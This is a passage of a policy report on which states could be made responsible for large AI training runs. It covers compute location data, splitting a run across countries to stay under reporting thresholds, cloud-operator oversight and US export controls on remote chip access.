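The 2024 study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues was the first attempt to map the chips that public clouds rent out for AI. They examined the websites and customer pages of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. In October 2023, these six companies offered 187 "cloud regions", clusters of linked data centres near a named city. The researchers recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each region.

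The 187 regions were in 39 countries and territories, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 such regions and the United States had 22, but the United States had better chips. Eight of the nine regions with the H100, the most powerful chip at the time, were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands. Most Chinese regions relied on the V100, a chip from 2017.

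The study divided the world into three groups. The United States, China and 15 other countries formed the "Compute North", which had chips suitable for training advanced models. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only older chips that were better suited to running finished models. The rest, including all of the world's poorer countries, were "Compute Deserts" with no public cloud compute for AI. Governments in the Compute North could demand an audit before a training run began, while those in the Compute Deserts had no site to inspect.

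This census counted regions, so one with a few dozen chips weighed as much as one with tens of thousands. It left out Google's own AI chips and the private clusters of companies such as Meta. It is also already out of date, since it lists Malaysia, now a major host, with a single region of V100s. A later Oxford count, cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), found that 32 countries host data centres with the compute for advanced AI development.

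Newer estimates measure computing power instead of counting places. The October 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* rest largely on customs records. They show that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report on the same figures, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. By number of chips, China has about 18 per cent, but many of its chips are weaker.

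| Measure | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud regions with AI chips | October 2023 | 22 of 101 | 27 of 101 |
| Performance of AI chip clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| AI compute acquired | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% |

The middle row comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. The three measures differ too much to show a trend, and customs data are least reliable for hidden chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all compute in China.

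Even with those errors, a location rule would depend heavily on the United States. If the United States and China both accepted it, the rule would cover about four-fifths of the compute acquired since 2022. If the United States stayed out, the rule would miss nearly three-quarters of that compute, however many other governments signed. Malaysia and all the remaining hosts share about 18 per cent, which by the estimate above would be enough for more than a hundred runs of 2 × 10²⁶ operations at once.

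### One run in four countries

Suppose an agreement requires each host to report any run on its territory that uses 10²⁶ operations or more. The sample developer plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold. It divides the work equally among Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Japan:

2 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 = 5 × 10²⁵

Each of the four countries hosts half the compute that would trigger a report, so none of them reports anything. All four governments have followed the rule, but the developer still has a model that the rule was meant to cover.

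On the earlier assumptions, each of the four sites would need about 14,500 H100s for 100 days and draw perhaps 20 megawatts. Officials could easily find such a building, but they would have no way of knowing that it was doing a quarter of a larger job.

Lowering the threshold helps only until the developer splits the run among more countries. At a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵, every country in the example would have to report, but adding a fifth country reduces each share to 4 × 10²⁵. A developer can avoid reporting under a threshold *T* by splitting a run of size *C* into more than *C/T* equal shares. Each reduction in *T* also requires inspectors to look at smaller, less worrying runs.

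The method of counting matters too. If officials know only how many chips a customer rented and for how long, they might assume that the chips ran at their peak. They would then put each quarter of the run at 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, and all four countries would report it. This cautious method would catch this developer, but it would miss one that split the run across six sites, and it would wrongly flag many runs well below the limit.

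### Training across distant sites

The example is worrying only if a developer can train one model in several countries. In ordinary training, groups of chips each process part of the data, calculate how the model's weights should change, and combine their results before the next step. Cruzes rates training as the least portable kind of AI work because the groups have to exchange these results so quickly.

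Distance adds two delays. Light takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through fibre, which is tolerable if each training step lasts several seconds. The volume of data is the greater problem. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of changes is about two terabytes. A 10-terabit-per-second link can send it in 1.6 seconds, but a 10-gigabit-per-second link needs 27 minutes, which is far too long for every step.

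Large companies have dealt with this by building fast private networks. Google disclosed in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network between new AI data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, so they could work on the same training jobs.

Researchers have also reduced how much data the sites must exchange. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the copies are combined. In a test on small models with eight groups of chips, it performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips spread over three continents. That run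 took about 6 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The four-country run would be over 3,000 times larger.

Some newer training methods are easier to divide among sites. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well. Distant sites can generate the attempts separately and need only an updated copy of the model from time to time. Prime Intellect trained a larger model this way in 2025, again using chips around the world.

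Small developers have trained across borders, and large ones have linked distant sites at great scale within one country. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations over four countries would combine cross-border training with that scale. It would cost more than a run at one site, since the developer would need better links or have to accept some loss of efficiency, and would have to deal with four landlords. An honest company has little reason to do this. A company that wants to avoid inspection might accept the extra cost, and a rule that rewards splitting would give it a reason to improve the technique.

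### Counting by developer

The obvious remedy is to add up a developer's compute wherever it is. Each host would send its records to a common register under an identifier for the customer's ultimate parent. The register would then contain four entries of 5 × 10²⁵ for the same group, totaling 2 × 10²⁶.

A threshold on each company's total compute would catch too much. A group that trained 50 unrelated models of 4 × 10²⁴ operations would reach the same total as one that trained a single model of 2 × 10²⁶, without making anything very powerful. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to all the compute that went into one model, and to use the company's total as a reason to ask questions. The European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 law on advanced AI both set thresholds for a model's training compute, regardless of how many buildings were used. The 2023 American executive order on AI,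 since revoked, had a similar threshold for models and a separate rule for computing clusters, which it defined as machines in a single data centre.

Hosts would have to report even small shares of a run for the register to add them up correctly. If each host ignored everything below 10²⁵ operations, a developer would need more than 20 sites to keep the whole run of 2 × 10²⁶ out of the register, which is possible but much harder than finding four. The register would also depend on hosts identifying the customer correctly and on a rule for aggregating linked data centres.

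Once compute is counted by developer, however, no single host state can answer for the whole run. Malaysia can vouch for the quarter it hosts but cannot make Indonesia disclose its records. Some other authority has to compare the entries and question the developer. A location rule that developers cannot evade by splitting a run between countries therefore needs the backing of a second responsible state or an international body.

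### Foreign law in a local building

A host can also agree to give up part of its authority. Reed Smith, a law firm, describes a data embassy as a data centre in one country under the jurisdiction and control of another. Estonia set up the first one, in Luxembourg, under an agreement of June 2017. It had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and wanted copies of its essential records abroad. According to ComplexDiscovery, these include its land, population and business registers. The agreement makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not search them without Estonia's consent.

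Saudi Arabia has considered a much broader arrangement than Estonia's, which was meant to protect government records. Its national communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment on 14 April 2025. The draft provides for data centres that host a foreign entity's "data, applications, infrastructure and services" under foreign law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that the draft has three kinds of hub and calls the states whose law would apply "guest countries". One kind is for a foreign government's own use, while the other two let private companies host data for customers under a foreign state's law.

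The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation*. The draft does not seem to have become law since. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a consultancy's July survey, lists nine new Saudi policies and drafts on AI and data, but not the hub law. This is weak evidence, because the survey covers only recent measures. Other governments may take up the idea, since the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) offers a general framework for such "digital embassies".

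These arrangements could defeat a simple location rule. If the sample developer trained its model in a Saudi hub under Chinese law, Saudi Arabia could say that it had promised not to interfere, and China could say that the computers were in Saudi Arabia. An AI agreement would have to decide in advance which country is responsible. It could choose the guest country whenever that country's law governs the site, it has joined the agreement, and its inspectors have a right of entry. Otherwise the host would remain responsible and could not use its promise of immunity as an excuse.

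Hosts have some room to bargain. Lawyers from the firm Baker Botts, writing for Bloomberg Law, expect a data centre treaty to grant as much immunity as the running of the site allows, but they also expect the host to insist that the site be used only for its stated purpose. A host could define that purpose as storage and ordinary services, which would exclude large training runs. It also keeps physical control of the surroundings. Nighat (2026) recounts in *Data embassies* that drone strikes in March 2026 hit Amazon's data centres in West Asia and brought airports to a standstill. A clause on applicable law cannot prevent such attacks, so a site still depends on the host government for defence, and that government can also switch off its electricity.

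### Data centres in orbit

A satellite has no host state, because no state may claim territory in outer space. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. If a satellite carrying AI chips is on the American registry, American law applies on board.

Computing in orbit has become a practical matter. In May 2025, China launched the first 12 satellites of a constellation meant to process data in orbit. That November, the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 and used it to train a very small language model. The same month, Google announced plans to test its own AI chips in orbit by early 2027.

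A company cannot choose a registry as freely as it can choose a place of incorporation. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a launching state may register a space object, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If an American company launches a satellite from New Zealand, both states qualify and must agree on which of them will register it. Registration then gives jurisdiction to a single state, which most connecting factors do not. This can fail in practice because some states register objects late or never, and because a satellite may be sold to a foreign company while its registration stays with the original state.

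The registry state cannot cheaply send inspectors to orbit. Its power is mainly on the ground, where it licenses the launch and the radio frequencies and can give orders to the operator. Another country may control the ground stations through which the model's data pass. A developer could also spread one run over satellites on four registries, and the sum from the earlier example would be the same.

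### The burden on small hosts

A location rule places a heavy burden on countries that may never have developed an advanced model. Malaysia's trade minister told the *Financial Times* that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country (Fortune, 2025). In response, the minister and a colleague set up a task force. Supervising training runs would be harder than tracking shipments, and most of the benefit would go to people in other countries.

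Malaysia chose to host the data centres. Governments compete for them, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors* names foreign investment as an attraction for hosts even when they accept foreign law. A state that takes the investment can reasonably take on some duties too. It can also pass the cost on through licence fees, since a few dozen inspectors cost little compared with a building that costs billions.

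That reply is weaker for a host acting alone. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), models trade in compute among 85 countries. The cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries, because chips make up most of it and have a world price. Modest regulatory burdens can cancel the advantage of cheap electricity, so a strict host may lose its customers to a lax one nearby. If every host in an agreement has the same duties, none has a regulatory disadvantage against the others, although all may lose some customers to states that have not joined. Lokshin also finds that a lack of credible institutions holds developing countries back more than the price of power does. Some buyers might therefore prefer a host with a reliable inspectorate.

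Agreeing to host a data centre is also different from agreeing to judge what its tenants make. Malaysia can reasonably agree to register large sites, count their chips, record their main customers, admit inspectors and stop a training run on request. It is poorly placed to decide whether a model is dangerous, or to answer for the three-quarters of a run that took place abroad. For those tasks it would need foreign specialists, records from other host states and the cooperation of the American company that runs the data centre.

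## Obligations attached to the company that runs the data centre

Malaysian officials can visit the data centre, but the American government can stop the sample developer's training run there by ordering the cloud company's headquarters to close the developer's account. Large cloud companies control their sites remotely, so an engineer in Seattle could close the account within minutes. The legal basis for the order is the nationality principle, applied to the cloud company instead of the developer.

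The power depends on what the American company does at the site. One company may own the building, another may rent out space and electricity in it, and a third may own the chips and rent them out by the hour. A landlord can cut off the electricity but usually has no customer account to lock. Most proposals for regulating operators therefore focus on the company that rents out the chips.

### Four roles for an operator

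Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do between governments and people who move money. Banks identify their customers, keep records and refuse some payments. Under the proposal, cloud companies would secure models, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules.

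The operator and its customer share the job of protecting the model from theft. The operator looks after the locks, guards and firewalls, and the customer looks after its own staff and passwords. Heim and colleagues judge that good operators can keep out opportunistic attackers but not government-backed hackers. Theft matters to the assignment of responsibility because a state that answers for a developer has no control over whoever steals its model.

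Record keeping would require little new work, since operators already record who rents which chips, and for how long, for billing. After an accident, a regulator could use these records to find out who trained the model. Verification would require operators to do more. If a customer with 20,000 chips declared that it was training several small models, the operator would check whether the use of the chips fit that account.

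To enforce the rules, an operator could refuse to rent out a large cluster until the developer proved it had the necessary approval. It could also slow a job down or close the account. It could not reliably block a particular model, because it does not know which model a customer is running unless it looks at confidential code or data. When Heim and colleagues wrote in early 2024, American law gave the government no explicit power to make operators stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might later misuse.

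The scheme is weakest where the operator and the developer are the same company or close partners. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. Both sides profit from fast progress, so they have reason to agree on a false report. Heim and colleagues want more outside scrutiny in these cases and a channel for whistleblowers. They also want the rules to cover a company's use of its own chips, since Google could otherwise say that it had no customer to report. The sample developer has no such partnership with its operator, which makes the operator's reports more trustworthy, although the operator still earns rent from the developer.

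### What an operator can see

Heim and colleagues used operators' privacy policies and six interviews with cloud companies to establish what these companies know about a customer's job.

| Information | Do operators collect it? | What it reveals | How a customer could mislead them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and payment details | Yes | Who the customer is | By faking much of it |
| Chips rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The largest run the customer could have made | Hardly at all |
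| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | The type and size of the job | By disguising the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of the chips in each machine | Some do | The same, more precisely | By disguising the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No | What the model is learning | The information is confidential from the start |

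The billing records are enough for a first estimate of a run's size. For each of the four sites in the earlier example, they would give a cautious estimate of 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, which readings from the chips would lower to the true figure of 5 × 10²⁵.

If the same American company ran the sites in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Japan, it could add the four figures and find the run's total of 2 × 10²⁶. None of the four host governments could do that from its own records. No single company could do it either if the developer rented each site from a different one. Criminals similarly split a large payment into small ones to avoid a bank's automatic report.

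A developer can train a model with one operator for a few weeks, save it unfinished and continue with another. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that operators record the rate of computing as well as the total, because a high rate can reveal a large run before it passes the threshold at any one operator. Operators could also share customer information in a form that protects trade secrets, though competitors in several countries would have to agree on how.

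It is harder to tell what type of job is running. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, with regular exchanges between machines and little traffic to the internet. They cite research in which software trained on more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten designs of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and no one was trying to hide anything.

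Even software that classified jobs with 95 per cent accuracy would raise many false alarms. If an operator checked 1,000 large jobs, of which ten were training runs that customers had to report, the software would wrongly flag about 50 of the others. Training methods have also changed since 2024, and a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning may look to an operator like ordinary use by the public.

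Governments worry most about things the operator does not know: what data the model is learning from, what the model can do, and whether the developer has run the required safety tests. Operators could in theory open their customers' files, but their contracts forbid it in most circumstances, and few developers would rent from a company that did.

Some modern chips, including the H100, support confidential computing, which means they have a sealed area whose contents the operator cannot read and can issue a signed statement about what ran inside it. A developer might use this to prove that it had run a certain test without revealing the model, though as of 2024 nobody had fully validated this at a working data centre. The seal would also prevent an operator from handing over the model if a government demanded it, which might reassure foreign customers.

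### Who runs data centres outside the United States

The importance of this route depends on how much of the world's compute foreign companies run. Richardson and colleagues made a first estimate from data they gathered in 2024. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where it gave no clear answer, they searched by hand. They checked all the data themselves and recorded 26 facts about each project.

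The resulting list covered 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a recorded value of $360 billion. A company counted as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Because chip counts were disclosed for few projects, the researchers used investment value as a stand-in for capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects only |
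|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of these data centre projects, but the ones they run are expensive. They were the only operators with any identified investment in 26 countries, as Chinese companies were in eight. Most of the Chinese share by value was inside China. Outside China, Chinese operators accounted for only 1 per cent of the value, mainly in Africa and South Asia.

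The largest gap is that 53 per cent of the projects have no identified operator. The American share by value would stay at 48 per cent if American companies ran none of these projects, and would rise to about 75 per cent if companies of each nationality ran the same share of them as of those with known operators. The search question probably also skewed the list towards projects that governments had promoted as national achievements, and information about China was scarce.

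Investment value is also a rough measure of capacity, because wages and building costs differ between countries, large buyers get discounts on chips, and some planned sites will never open. About 12 per cent of the projects, and 30 per cent of those in Malaysia, had reported delays, cancellations or similar problems. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, so the survey excludes two years of rapid construction.

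### The 76 per cent estimate

To estimate how much of the world's compute the American government could reach, Richardson and colleagues combined their survey with a figure from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Synergy put 54 per cent of world capacity in the United States. American companies run 48 per cent of the rest, if the survey is representative:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

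On this estimate, the United States has a legal route to about 76 per cent of the world's compute, 54 per cent through its territory and another 22 per cent through its companies. Using the survey's figure for AI projects, 56 per cent, raises the total to about 80 per cent.

Strictly, the two figures should not be combined, because they measure different things. Synergy's appears to be a share of hyperscale capacity, meaning the very large data centres of companies such as Amazon and Google. The survey's is a share of money in projects of every size, some of them unbuilt. A proper calculation would need the American share of hyperscale capacity outside the United States. That share may well be higher than the survey's 48 per cent, because American companies dominate the hyperscale business, but the survey's thin coverage of China pushes its figure up.

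Epoch AI's newer figures for AI compute allow a rough check. They show 72 per cent in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, where American cloud companies have to work through local partners. If American companies run 48 per cent of the remaining 18 per cent, that adds about 9 points to the 72, for a total of 81 per cent.

The share that the US government could inspect or switch off through these companies is probably smaller. The survey's starting list of American operators included Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for other companies' machines, and Dell and VMware, which are better known for hardware and software. The researchers checked what each company did at each site, but a company can run a building without seeing what its tenants are computing.

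### Laws that work through the operator

The best-known law of this kind is the American CLOUD Act of 2018. In 2013 investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails stored in Dublin, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. The dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the Act. It requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Because the test is control of the data, the Act can also apply to a foreign provider that does enough business in the United States for American courts to have jurisdiction over it.

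The Act would be of limited use for supervising AI. Investigators still need a warrant or other legal order, normally in a criminal case, so they could obtain the billing records of the sample developer's run only if someone might have committed a crime. The Act gives nobody the power to stop the run. It also allows agreements with other governments, and those the United States has made with the United Kingdom and Australia let each side's investigators seek data directly from the other's providers. Richardson and colleagues expect American claims over data centres abroad to need similar negotiations.

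China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens and organisations to assist the state's intelligence work when asked. This duty is broader and vaguer than the one in the CLOUD Act. The Chinese government says it does not ask companies to break the law in other countries, but foreign customers can do little to check this. If the sample developer moved its training to an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia, China could require the operator's help under this law, in addition to having ties to the parent company.

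A January 2024 proposal by the US Bureau of Industry and Security came closer to the scheme that Heim and colleagues describe. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any transaction that they knew could let a foreigner train a large model with abilities useful for malicious hacking. The government could have restricted the accounts of particular foreigners, or of customers from a whole country, after finding that they used American services for such activity.

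The proposed rule might not have covered the company running the data centre in Malaysia. It applied to "United States persons". The executive order behind it defines that term to include an American company's foreign branches but does not mention foreign subsidiaries. Those who commented on the term wanted subsidiaries left out. If a Malaysian subsidiary ran the site, the rule might have applied to it only as a reseller of its parent's services.

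The rule does not seem to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted in March 2025. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) also lists no final version, though it is an automated record and therefore weaker evidence. The part on AI training had already lost its legal basis on 20 January 2025, when a later order revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A note to the US Code on CustomsMobile confirms the revocation.

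American policy has since concentrated on the chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the Bureau regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill then went to a Senate committee, according to Latham & Watkins, a law firm. The Bureau's rule of November 2026 favours American operators. Morrison Foerster explains that it now requires a licence for advanced chips for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but exempts qualifying recipients with an American headquarters or parent. If that helps American companies to build more of Malaysia's data centres, it will extend the American government's reach there.

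### The host's objection

Governments often support local data centres because they do not want to depend on foreign ones. India's data centre policy links domestic sites to the national interest, and the European Commission calls them essential to European sovereignty. A state that hosts an American-run data centre can object that, although it supplied the land and electricity, another government can still demand the tenants' data or have the tenants disconnected.

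A cloud provider's legal obligations in one country can affect its customers in another. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the United States used its foreign intelligence powers to order access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara had broken no Indian law, but Microsoft had to consider regulators outside India. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

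Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies operate 53 per cent of the investment in their survey. That figure seems to include Chinese companies inside China, and without them it is about 49 per cent. They suggest that a powerful, working data centre may be worth some exposure to foreign law, especially if local projects in the host country have tended to stall. A host government that disagrees can bargain with the operator's home state, or spend its money on training workers and using AI instead.

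On this reply, the host does lose some control, but it keeps its own powers over the site, including those over the licence and the electricity supply. The home state would also lose its power if it used it too freely. Some who commented on the American customer identification plan warned that foreign customers would move to companies based in other countries. If they did, Washington could reach fewer customers.

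### Answering for the customer

The United States can regulate much of the world's compute, so an agreement could make it answer for every developer that rents compute from an American company. This rule would cover the sample developer even if China, Singapore and Malaysia did not join. To escape it, the developer would have to find a non-American supplier, which takes longer than registering a new company.

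A developer that wanted to avoid these obligations could probably find another provider. Chinese companies also rent out computing power in South-East Asia, and a rich developer can buy chips and run them itself. Customers with something to hide might be the most willing to pay for the move.

The United States would also have to answer for things its companies cannot see. An American operator may know that the sample developer used 5 × 10²⁵ operations in Malaysia but not what the model can do, because the researchers who know that are in London. To protect itself, the American government might demand access to customers' code and test results, or tell cloud companies to turn foreign developers away. Other governments would also worry, because the United States would be supervising its own companies' competitors.

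Banking rules offer a model for a narrower duty. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to make their banks identify customers and report suspicious payments. It does not hold a country responsible for every crime that a bank's customer commits. Heim and colleagues propose a similar body for compute. The United States would then answer for an American operator that failed to identify the developer, kept no records, or went on renting out chips after an order to stop. An agreement could also make the United States answer for the run itself if it had received a report and done nothing.

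Someone other than the data centre operator would still have to judge the model. To ease allies' concerns about privacy, Heim and colleagues suggest that American operators could report to the government of the country where the customer is domiciled, if that government shares some information with Washington. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement. If domicile meant place of incorporation, the report on the sample developer would go to Singapore, which would otherwise have little way of knowing what the company was doing in Malaysia. If Singapore had not joined the agreement, or ignored the report, the duty to judge the model could pass to the United States, which can at least have the account closed.

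## Obligations that follow the chips and the customer

Even if a Malaysian company ran the data centre, the American government would have some power over the sample developer's training run, because the chips are of American design. Under a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips in any foreign country if they know that the chips will do a large amount of computing for a customer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another listed country. The rule combines two connecting factors, the origin of the chip and the home of the customer's parent, and applies whoever owns the data centre.

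### Buying and renting

Until then, American law treated buying a chip and renting one very differently. A Chinese company that wanted 1,000 advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia had needed an American licence since November 2023. It could generally rent the same 1,000 chips from a Malaysian owner without one, sending instructions and receiving results while the chips stayed where they were. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

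In May 2025 the Bureau warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud company would train a model for a Chinese customer to use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

In July 2026 the United States alleged that Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, had trained its Kimi K3 model on chips in Thailand. Even if true, this does not establish a breach of the rules in force at the time. If Moonshot or a subsidiary bought the chips, the seller needed a licence. If an independent Thai company owned them and rented them out, probably nobody needed one. The chips would have done the same work in both cases, so an investigator would have had to read contracts and share registers to tell them apart.

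The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, added to the pressure on Washington. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports allegations that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through regional subsidiaries. The company denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. Indonesian officials raided its Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks without their chips. The missing chips suggest smuggling, which was already illegal, more than renting. Still, Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal.

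### Three years of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the headquarters test but applied it only to companies that were to receive the chips themselves.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a far more ambitious scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some advanced models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. The lowest contained Macau and the 22 countries then in Country Group D:5, an American list of states under arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran. Each country in the middle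 tier had a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which its government could double by giving the US government certain assurances.

Those assurances were the closest the United States came in its chip rules to asking a host government to answer for the compute on its territory. They never had a chance to work, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. That rule had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide licence provision, so some exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed too.

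The Bureau of Industry and Security replied on 31 May 2026 that it had not. It added in its guidance that "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance did not define the term. *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, an alert from the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the headquarters requirement as one of strict liability, which means a seller can break it without knowing that the buyer has a Chinese parent.

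None of this covered renting compute. The November rule does, and it also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the repeal also removed the control on model weights. Current American rules therefore attach obligations to the chip and the customer, but no longer include the one provision that would have attached them to the model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a Bureau rule written outside the Bureau.

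### How section 744.24 works

The new control is in section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It applies when someone exports a chip from the United States, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.

It covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. Many of these chips are made in Taiwan and never pass through the United States. American export law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. Many foreign machines are exempt from American export rules if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. According to Morrison Foerster, Section 744.24 removes that exemption, so putting the chips into a Malaysian server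 does not free a supplier from the rules.

The supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use at the time of the transaction. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls for "robust due diligence" by data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters. These companies must look for any ownership or control by persons in the listed countries, even though the licence requirement depends on headquarters. A seller that made proper checks but was deceived by a front company with convincing documents may not have violated section 744.24, though the same defence would fail under the strict-liability rule for buying chips.

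The headquarters test determines which customers the rule covers. The rule applies to direct and indirect access, and to computing provided "to or for" those customers. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid it just by contracting through a Malaysian reseller, as long as the supplier knows who is behind the reseller.

The computing must also exceed 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the rule's threshold for a significant amount. An operator must add up what it provides across data centres that are networked to share resources and work as one. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

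Chips already abroad can come under the rule later. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks and in 2027 rents them all to a Beijing developer. The chips have not moved, but American export law treats a change in their use within a foreign country as a transfer. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale.

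Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027. Operators that want to continue must obtain a licence by then or "face future export restrictions". Threatening to withhold future shipments avoids a legal difficulty, because an operator that carries on with an old contract may not be exporting or transferring anything, and for years the Bureau's published position was that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind as significant but contestable.

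Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products a shop displays or the videos a social network plays next, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on recommendations. It is also hard to police, because an operator that cannot read its customer's code will struggle to confirm that 10,000 chips are ranking videos and not training a language model.

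Officials will consider licence applications from anyone else case by case. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies seeking to receive chips in other countries. On paper, at least, such a company still has a better chance of being allowed to rent chips than to buy them.

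### How much computing the threshold allows

Total processing performance (TPP) measures the peak speed of a chip. To calculate it, officials multiply the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, so the result is the same. The threshold is therefore equivalent to

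12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The Diffusion Rule implies the same TPP per chip, since its national quota of 790 million TPP came to about 50,000 high-end chips. For Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the threshold is only about 330 chips.

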